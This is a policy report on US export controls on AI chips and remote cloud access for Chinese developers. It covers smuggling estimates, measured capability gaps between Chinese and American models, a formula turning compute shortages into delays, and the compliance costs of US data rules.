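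Chinese developers are less likely to turn to the United States after the November rule than they might seem, even though it might look like the obvious place to go. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict remote use of chips in the United States, and a developer that signed a three-year lease in Virginia today could lose access as soon as Congress passed the bill and BIS wrote a rule. American data centres also have plenty of other customers, so they have little reason to take on a politically awkward one.

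### Engineers

In May 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft had asked 700 to 800 people in its Chinese cloud and AI operations to consider transferring to the United States, Ireland, Australia or New Zealand. Most were engineers with Chinese citizenship. Microsoft described the offer as part of running a global business and said it would stay in China.

The request came while the Biden administration was proposing stricter checks on foreign cloud customers. The US data rule that took effect a year later gave companies a more concrete reason to move people. An engineer who lives in Shanghai is a covered person under the rule, so his employer has to limit which data he can read. That restriction generally ends if he moves to Dublin.

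An employer can also leave engineers where they are and move their work. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China were helping to maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department under American supervision. Microsoft then said it would stop using engineers in China for that work. Moving the work is faster than relocating hundreds of families, but the company loses the engineers' experience with those systems.

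A Chinese developer gains less by moving staff. Its engineers can control a Malaysian cluster from Beijing, and sending them to Kuala Lumpur doesn't change the location of the company's headquarters, which triggers the remote-access rule.

### Tesla's driving video

Tesla, the American carmaker, trains its driver-assistance software on video from customers' cars, but American video doesn't show the signs, lane rules and driving habits found on Chinese streets. On an earnings call on 29 January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that China wouldn't let the company send its training video abroad and that the US government wouldn't let it train in China.

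Musk described both restrictions as more absolute than they are in law. Tesla could have applied for a security assessment to export the video, and the Chinese regulator approves some applications. American export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but they didn't forbid an American company to train a model there on weaker or Chinese-made chips. Musk didn't specify which rule he had in mind. He was probably describing a practical impasse, in which Tesla could not count on Chinese approval and would not train on inferior hardware.

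Tesla moved neither the video nor the chips. Musk said the company was training on publicly available online video of Chinese streets and on a simulator. He gave bus lanes as an example of what the software had to learn, because Chinese cities open them to cars only at certain hours and automatically fine drivers who use them at other times. A simulator can teach this kind of rule well because someone can write it down. It is less useful for teaching how riders of electric scooters behave at a crowded junction, which nobody can specify in advance and which Tesla's own cars had recorded.

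In February 2025 Tesla released assisted driving on city streets to some Chinese customers. In November Musk told shareholders that the company had partial approval in China and hoped for full approval in early 2026. Chinese media then reported that Tesla had set up a training centre in China to adapt its software to local roads, which would mean that it had moved computing power to the data after all. By then US export controls had eased, because BIS had begun to consider sales of H200-class chips to China case by case.

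A carmaker can accept this arrangement because it wants a model specific to Chinese roads. However, the Chinese video improves the software only in China unless the company can lawfully export the resulting parameters and combine them with its other training.

### The rental market around 19 November

Nvidia had started to limit its cloud customers' Chinese business before the US government did. Stan, citing the *Financial Times*, reported on 3 November 2026 that the company was telling cloud providers to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia's sales staff gave this instruction verbally, and it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

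Nvidia's condition limits the share of a provider's chips that Chinese companies can rent, rather than the total amount, as the remote-access rule does. A provider with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and meet Nvidia's condition, yet exceed the American threshold more than six times over. A provider that rented all of its 700 H100s to Chinese customers would stay below the threshold but break Nvidia's condition. Nvidia's condition would have let big providers keep a large Chinese business.

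#### A rush for capacity

By 12 November, Chinese companies were trying to reserve chips abroad before Washington acted. Three people told Reuters that some had contacted data-centre operators and that a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in capacity (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, AsiaOne, 2026). Smaller laboratories were considering approaches to large providers in South-East Asia.

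They feared that the Senate would now pass the Remote Access Security Act because of a scandal over the ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under American investigation. Instead, BIS imposed the restriction four days after the Reuters report, and the reservations offered little protection against it. Even data centres already serving large Chinese customers need a licence by mid-February, and suppliers need one to ship any promised chips that hadn't yet left the factory.

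#### Suppliers stop shipping

Nvidia's suppliers went further than the rule required. In the week after it took effect, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a *Financial Times* report in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro, two American server makers, told buyers there that Nvidia wouldn't let their orders ship. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The rule also names Brazil, but the report doesn't list it among the affected countries.

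*Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a second reaction, which CNBC learned of from two people. Companies that sell Nvidia chips told "neoclouds", firms that mainly rent out AI computing capacity, that they would not supply them if any of that capacity went to Chinese companies. The rule permits smaller rentals, but a seller has good reason to refuse altogether, because it could face penalties for ignoring signs that a customer would exceed the limit, and a flat ban is cheaper than investigating every tenant's ownership. If sellers keep to this position, a Shanghai company that wants 64 chips for a tumour detector will find it harder to rent them, although the rule wasn't aimed at projects of that size.

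The reaction left some chips without users. Stan reports that thousands of B300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, went up for sale after 19 November, and that many were originally meant for data centres that served Chinese companies. Asian operators began looking for American tenants, and the rent for a B300 fell by about 7 per cent in a month. Nanos and colleagues add that banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects.

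The fall in rents is weak evidence that Chinese companies had been an important part of demand, since rents also fall when suppliers install more chips. The fall was also modest. If other customers take over the capacity at a slightly lower price, Chinese developers lose access to the chips, but most operators stay in business.

#### Spending moves back to China

On 2 December, four people told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, China's three largest buyers, were redirecting part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives (*Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs*, 2026). These plans could change, and the companies may not find enough Chinese chips to buy. But they made the change within two weeks of the rule, before anyone knew how many licences BIS would grant, which suggests that they don't expect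 many.

SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek once assumed, that sum would rent about 240,000 chips for three years. Newer chips cost more, so the real number would be lower, but losing all of that business would still mean a large loss of capacity. Some of the delayed projects may resume with a licence or a different tenant. SemiAnalysis sells this kind of data to investors and chip companies, so it benefits when a striking figure attracts attention. The count may still be right, but outsiders can't check it contract by contract.

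The firm expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and to keep running their models abroad. The rule encourages this, because it restricts large training runs much more than it restricts serving users from many small sites. Data law favours the same split. A developer that trains in China can keep its Chinese data there and export only the finished model. If it serves Europeans from a data centre outside China, it can also avoid transferring their conversations to China, as long as its staff there can't read them.

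The available hardware favours the opposite arrangement. Chinese chips have so far been more successful at running models than at training them, so a company choosing freely would train on Nvidia chips abroad and serve Chinese users from domestic chips. Alibaba and ByteDance were doing something close to this in 2025. For the forecast to come true, the companies will need either Chinese chips that are good enough for large training runs or enough Nvidia chips inside China. They could also postpone the problem if BIS grants licences to the data centres they already use, and those decisions are due by mid-February.

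## Have limits on compute slowed Chinese developers?

Limits on compute have probably delayed the best Chinese models by months rather than years. The limits seem to have had a larger effect on how many people Chinese companies can serve. Nobody has measured the delay directly, because that would require knowing how far along Chinese developers would be if they had been able to buy or rent any chips they could afford.

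The gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show on its own whether the limits slowed Chinese developers, though both sides of the debate quote it. Suppose the best Chinese model is eight months behind the best American one. Without the limits, Chinese developers might have drawn level, or they might still have been eight months behind because they have less money. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models and chips, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. The shortage could even have helped a little, by forcing Chinese engineers to find ways to save compute that they would otherwise have ignored.

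The United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022, but Epoch's index of model capabilities starts in January 2023, so it can't be used to compare the gap before and after the controls.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measured the lag as the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023.

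Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops. A comparison made just after a big Chinese release therefore makes the lag look smaller than it usually is. Epoch reports that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the top American ones are closed, so this is a fair but imperfect proxy for the gap between the two countries.

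The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a wider gap. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from the design of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty by finding the values that best fit the test results. It gives equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

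The measured gap depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 both scored 96 per cent on one public mathematics contest, but on a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 scored 44. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 appeared about two months behind. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so a wide gap serves its interests. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and its estimate of the gap is close to Epoch's long-run average.

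*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which found that recent open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute used 70 narrow tests, and the lag was somewhat longer on simulated attacks that take many steps.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
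| Epoch AI, Chinese against American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, open against closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, open models on cyber tests, in Clark | First half of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Then came Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, it beat Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

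A week later, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI reached a different result. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The testers ran only a few evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures the most the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. Still, Axios's headline was premature, because Chinese developers had come close on popular tasks but remained well behind on some hard ones.

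### How much compute do Chinese companies have?

Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Their totals for China vary mostly because they count different things.

- At the end of 2025, Chinese companies *owned* just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The share had fallen over time.
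- About 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has *ended up in* China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States. Epoch AI derives these shares from customs records.
- Chinese companies *could use* about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a supply-side estimate with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million, and it includes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

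ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, also estimated the figure from the demand side by adding up how much compute China's AI industry would need for its known work. The second analyst also arrived at about 2.8 million. However, he had already seen his colleague's figure and admits to a good deal of guesswork, so the agreement offers limited reassurance.

Rented compute is the least certain part of the estimates. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of nine million, which is three times ChinaTalk's total for all compute. The range is wide because cloud providers don't disclose their customers. The remote-access rule restricts rented compute, so nobody outside the industry can say whether the rule affects a quarter of the compute Chinese developers use or most of it.

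Even the middle estimates imply a severe shortage. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic probably had more than one million, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. By ChinaTalk's figure, the whole Chinese industry had roughly as much compute as those two companies combined, shared among Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and many others.

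A shortage on that scale doesn't necessarily prevent a large training run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, all on its own Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But if its chips worked together as efficiently as DeepSeek's did in 2024, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six weeks, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations than that. That condition may not hold, because Chinese chips have done better at running models than at training them.

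The chip shortage probably affects the experiments before the final training run more than the run itself. Developers try many small models before committing to a large one, and with fewer chips they have to test fewer ideas or wait longer for results. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* reports that Chinese companies have trained on mixed fleets of A100s, H100s, H800s and H20s, which wastes some of their compute.

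### What developers say, and which models came late

Chinese developers have complained for years about limited access to chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to less training compute. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' demand used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

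These developers have reasons to exaggerate the shortage. They can blame it, and therefore Washington, for a second-best model, and complaining might persuade American officials to relax the rules. They also have reasons to keep quiet, because customers don't like to hear that a supplier is short of capacity and Beijing prefers stories of self-reliance. The DeepSeek report is the most credible of the three because it identifies a specific weakness in a product the company wanted people to use, though it is still only the developer's own diagnosis.

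Companies' actions are better evidence. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions four days after releasing Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its compute. A start-up is unlikely to turn away paying customers to make a political point, so the shortage was probably real. But popular American services have also run short of capacity, so the pause alone doesn't show how much of the shortage came from export controls.

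In November 2026, several companies reported or expected delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the most detailed account, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month. It then hoped to release it at the end of the year, but the remote-access rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major models but expected the gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. In *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, Cornelißen (2026) calculates that Kimi K4 would in that case arrive in mid-2027. He also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad had been decisive for Kimi K3.

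The delay to GLM-5.5 is weak evidence that the rule slowed Z.ai, which was already about to miss its date when the rule took effect on 19 November. One of the sources also blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Tencent told investors in November that its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). That is too soon for the rule to be the cause, since it lets existing data centres operate until February. Both delays could have come from earlier chip controls or from ordinary engineering problems, which also delay models in California.

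Z.ai offers a small example of how developers adapt to limited compute. While waiting on GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters, it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claimed that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

### Chips that arrived anyway

The controls can slow developers only as far as they keep chips out, and many chips have reached China despite them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. The 90 per cent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

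Epoch combined two methods to make the estimate. The first starts with publicly alleged cases of chips being diverted from legitimate supply chains to China. These total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about 90% of them from two cases, one involving Supermicro employees and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undiscovered cases. The second method multiplies the number of grey-market dealers in China by the quantity each one sells. The two medians were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

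Most of the uncertainty comes from one guess, the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch assumes a median of 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 80, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The two big cases are also uncertain. American prosecutors accuse the Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, but their explicit allegation that servers reached China covers only $510 million worth. Estimates by the Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk are in the same range as Epoch's, but the three aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from the Center's figure and Epoch borrowed part of the Center's method.

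Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis write that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly 1.1 million H100s. The total computing power would be greater if many of the chips are newer.

Nanos and colleagues support the claim with customs data. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a server is shipped, while China records where it was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's statistics. They acknowledge that trade statistics never match exactly and that the customs category includes ordinary servers that are legal to sell to China. But they point out that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost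 $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that only servers full of AI chips reach. They count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

The price is good evidence that the shipments contain AI chips, but it can't show whether the exporter had a licence. Some sales to China were legal in 2026, and a legally sold server with eight H200s would also be expensive. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate also relies partly on private sources that outsiders can't examine. Epoch AI's work on Malaysia points in the same direction, with smaller numbers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the difference "consistent with" smuggling.

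The larger claim looks possible on a rough check. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch's 660,000 for the years up to 2025 gives nearly 1.3 million. This total is on the high side because it counts all of the suspicious trade as smuggling.

Smuggling weakens export controls, but they still limit how much compute developers can get. Epoch notes that smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price. At those prices, a developer with a fixed budget would get half to two-thirds as many chips. Buyers of smuggled chips also can't expect the manufacturer to repair them.

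### Licensed sales and Chinese chips

The United States has also allowed large sales. Before it restricted the H20 in April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. After BIS began reviewing H200 sales case by case in January 2026, Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers by early March. It then reportedly stopped because the Chinese government hadn't approved the imports, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Nvidia's chief executive said in mid-March that production would restart.

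Some of China's chip shortage therefore results from Beijing's policy rather than American rules. After Washington lifted its restriction on the H20, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, presumably to create a market for Chinese ones.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), concludes that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million is also slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute that Chinese companies had. CFR argues for keeping the controls, and the three million figure is hypothetical, but the comparison suggests that the limits keep out a large amount of compute.

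Chinese manufacturers can't yet make up the shortfall. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and possibly only about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked next to the processor, and export controls restrict its sale to China. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which together would give it about 100 times Huawei's output. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, it would still reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

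Huawei's growth could help explain why the gap in models has stayed small while the gap in chips has widened, because Chinese companies can run existing models on Huawei's Ascend chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. As they do more of this, China's total computing power becomes a less reliable guide to how much a laboratory has available for its next model.

### What a tenfold shortage costs

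Developers also need less compute every year for the same result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so a model that took 600 chips to train one year would take about 100 the next. Kaplan, of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed the most to recent gains in model capabilities.

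In Epoch's data, DeepSeek, for example, gained eight points on the capabilities index in six months with 12 per cent more training compute. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 operations to train and scored 136.5. An experimental version of V3.2, released that September, took 3.8 × 10^24 and scored 144.7. The average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026 was also eight points.

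If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it is easy to convert a shortage of compute into a delay. Suppose an American developer trains a model today and a Chinese developer has a tenth of the compute. The Chinese developer can match that model once the methods have become ten times as efficient:

6^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years.

A threefold shortage costs about seven months and a twofold one about five. The delays are shorter if both developers' compute is growing too, because the whole field then moves faster. The last column assumes that compute trebles every year on both sides:

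| Shortage | Delay if only efficiency grows | Delay if compute also trebles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Threefold | 7.4 months | 4.6 months |
| Tenfold | 15.4 months | 9.6 months |

The calculation assumes that the Chinese developer learns the new methods as soon as the American one does, which is plausible for published research but much less so for trade secrets. It also assumes that the methods work as well in small runs as in large ones, and that the shortage stays tenfold. Finally, the shortage must apply to the compute a developer can devote to a model, which a country's total may not reflect.

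Efficiency gains also depend on compute, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips may not improve its efficiency sixfold a year unless it can copy from others. If it improves more slowly, the delay would grow over time.

One objection to this calculation is that the American developer gains from efficiency too. After 1.3 years, the Chinese developer has matched today's American model, but the American developer has used the same better methods on ten times the compute, so on these assumptions the gap stays at 1.3 years.

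Whether that makes the limits a success depends on their purpose. A tenfold shortage of compute is enough to stay ahead of a rival for as long as the shortage lasts. But it only delays the rival's first model that can, say, hack into a power company by 15 months, so the limits fail if they are meant to prevent such a model altogether. The delay could still be valuable if the power company uses it to fix its software.

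#### Does the calculation fit the evidence?

Chinese developers seem to lag by less than the gap in compute would suggest. Epoch estimates from customs data that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. That ratio would imply a lag of 13 months if developers in each country used the same share of their country's compute. Epoch, CAISI and UK AISI have measured lags of four to eight months in 2026.

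Individual models fit even worse. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November, took about 4 × 10^24. With some 120 times less compute, Moonshot came within two and a half points of Grok 4's score, close enough for the margins of error to overlap. The formula would have predicted a delay of 2.7 years, and it took four months. (Epoch labels the figure for Grok 4 "speculative", and xAI may simply have used its chips badly.)

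Several things could explain the difference. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else paid for. Analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) think efficiency also contributed. Rented and smuggled chips must account for some of the difference. The benchmarks may also make Chinese models look better than they are, as CAISI's private tests suggest.

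The formula is more useful for estimating what would have happened without the limits, because that depends on how much more compute Chinese developers would have had. If they would have had two or three times as much, the limits delayed them by roughly three to seven months. That multiple is a guess. Chinese companies spent $18 billion on H20s, a deliberately weakened chip, and paid smugglers' prices for better ones, so they clearly wanted more compute than they got. But given their lower revenue, they probably would not have bought ten times as much. Since the formula seems to overstate delays, the lower end of the range is more likely than the upper.

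### Training one model and running many copies

A shortage of compute mostly causes delay in training, because a developer can wait for methods that need less compute. But such methods don't remove the disadvantage in everyday use. Suppose two countries have equally good models, and one has seven times as many chips, so it can run seven times as many copies. If engineers then halve the compute needed for each answer, both countries can run twice as many copies, and the ratio is still seven to one.

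Moonshot had enough compute to train Kimi K3, which impressed people in Silicon Valley, but within four days it couldn't serve everyone who wanted to pay for the model. Subscriptions it can't sell leave it with less money to train Kimi K4, so a shortage of chips for serving users can indirectly slow the next model.

For the security argument, the number of copies of a model sometimes matters as much as their quality. In the tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven of ten. If each attempt is independent, an attacker would need 22 attempts with Kimi K3 for a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but only two with the best American model. An attacker with plenty of chips can partly make up for a weaker model by trying more often, so a chip shortage hurts users of weaker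 models more. However, the simulation had no defenders, and defenders on a real network would notice 20 failed attacks.

Many of the dangers that BIS lists require running only a few copies of a model. A planning assistant for one military headquarters, or a tool for breaking into one ministry, could run on a small cluster that any large country can obtain. Searching all of a rival's software for flaws, or automating much of an economy, takes a huge number of chips, so limits on compute are far better suited to restricting these large-scale uses.

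The limits also don't stop people outside China from running models that companies have already published. CAISI, for example, tested DeepSeek V4 on rented H200s and B200s. A compute shortage in China therefore limits what Moonshot can earn from Kimi K3 more than it limits the number of copies worldwide.

### After February 2027

The grace period for existing data centres ends on 17 February 2027. If BIS grants few licences and enforces the rule after that date, Chinese developers will lose a large amount of compute at a known time. This will give researchers their best chance so far to measure how much compute matters to those developers.

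The effects won't show up immediately, because a developer that finished its main training run in January can spend the spring on later training and release the model in May. Moonshot's schedule is a better indicator. If Kimi K4 comes out in early 2027, about six months after K3, either losing overseas chips will have had little effect or Moonshot will have found others. A release in the summer or later would match the company's warning. By the efficiency formula, losing about 60 per cent of its compute would delay a developer by six months.

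The average gap could be misleading because American laboratories tightened their defences against distillation in the same autumn. Comparing ByteDance and DeepSeek might help separate the two causes. ByteDance planned to rely on chips in Malaysia and reportedly banned the distillation of rivals' models, so the chip rule should hurt it more than the new safeguards do. The safeguards should matter more for DeepSeek, which was still training in China in late 2025 and allegedly relied on distillation. If ByteDance falls further behind while DeepSeek keeps pace, compute is the likelier cause. This evidence would be suggestive at best, since it would come from only two companies and both could change their practices.

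Private tests such as CAISI's will be more informative than public rankings. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. CAISI had measured an eight-month lag in April, so a nine-month lag would be little evidence that the rule had worked. A lag of 12 months or more on the same tests, lasting through several Chinese releases, would be hard to explain without the rule.

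If the gap doesn't widen, BIS may have granted most of the licences, smuggled chips may have replaced rented ones, or Chinese companies may have got enough H200s and Ascend chips at home. Smuggling would appear in the customs data as more expensive servers arriving from countries that report few exports. A steady gap would suggest that compute matters less than its defenders think only if none of these things happened. Researchers should also watch prices, waiting lists and limits on use, because Chinese companies might protect the training of their next model by giving fewer chips to customers of the current one.

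## What do the limits cost those who impose them and third countries?

The limits cost American companies money, but the largest new burden probably falls on South-East Asia, where operators planned data centres around Chinese customers. China also bears costs, partly because its own government keeps out some foreign chips. Most of the figures are forecasts or amounts at risk, so adding them up would not give the total losses.

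### Compliance with the American data rule

In the preamble to its rule on Americans' data, the Department of Justice estimated that the rule would cost about $459 million a year, including lost business, security measures and compliance work. It expected the rule to affect about 3,000 companies in data brokerage and 1,500 that make restricted deals, so the average cost is roughly $102,000 a year per company. About nine in ten of these companies are small businesses.

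The department called the cost very low because it equals about 0.3 per cent of revenue in the American data-processing and web-hosting industry. But that revenue includes the sales of many firms that do not deal with covered persons, so the comparison is a poor measure of the burden on a small broker that does.

The estimate could be too high or too low. The department had little data on these markets and counted whole industry categories, including companies that the rule probably doesn't affect. Enforcement has also been light, so some companies may have spent less than the department assumed. But the estimate leaves out indirect costs, which the department considered too speculative to quantify.

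For some companies, the main burden is reorganising their staff. In one of the rule's examples, an IT team in a country of concern works for an American genetic-testing company and can access systems that hold customers' genomes. The rule prohibits this, so the company has to cut off the team's access or hire elsewhere.

One commenter pointed out that engineers who fix software often see user data in the course of a worldwide workflow. Separating the restricted part of that workflow can cost more than applying the security requirements to all of it. The department thought applying them to everything could work, but a company that does this will pay to protect data that the rule doesn't cover.

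The Remote Access Security Act would create similar work for cloud companies. Wise expects they would need to check customers more strictly and keep records of individual transactions.

### Medical and genomic research

The American data rule allows an American researcher and a Chinese one to exchange bulk genomic data while they write a paper together, provided that no money or other benefit changes hands. If a Chinese university funds the American's study and the grant requires her to share the data, the same exchange is prohibited data brokerage. The rule therefore threatens Chinese funding for American laboratories more than it threatens joint papers.

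A separate policy goes further by restricting access even when no data is sold. Since April 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has barred institutions in the six countries of concern from its controlled-access databases, which hold genomes and health records that scientists must apply to use. A cancer researcher in Shanghai, for example, can lose access.

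European transfer rules have disrupted research with the United States, an ally. *Science* reported in 2019 that Finland's public health institute had stopped sending data to a long-running NIH study of type 2 diabetes after the GDPR took effect. As a federal agency, the NIH couldn't sign standard contractual clauses that would subject it to European courts and audits. Three networks of European academies, ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM, estimated in 2021 that such problems had affected more than 5,000 NIH collaborations with European partners in 2019. "Affected" could mean anything from extra paperwork to a complete stop, so the figure doesn't show how much research Europe and the United States lost.

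The Finnish case is a cost of the transfer rules, because the same scientists could still study the data in Finland. The 2023 EU–US framework doesn't solve the problem, since US federal agencies can't join it.

### Revenue for American chip and cloud companies

Nvidia's accounts give the clearest figures for lost chip sales. After the US government restricted exports of its H20 chip in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It also said it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. China, including Hong Kong, had provided about $17 billion of Nvidia's $130 billion revenue in the year to January 2025.

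Nvidia's lost sales to China overstate the damage if customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, because factories can make chips for them instead. The H20 charge was a more definite loss because Nvidia had weakened that chip for the Chinese market and few other customers wanted it.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), an independent study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value after Washington restricted their Chinese customers. Bank lending to these suppliers, their profits and their employment also fell. The $130 billion reflects what investors expected the export controls to cost, and it covers restrictions on many goods besides AI chips.

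The remote-access rule may help American cloud companies in South-East Asia, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted them from the licence requirement for Singapore and the four other named countries. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, calls the result a two-tier market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can expand in Singapore without a licence, while a local competitor needs one even if it has no Chinese customers.

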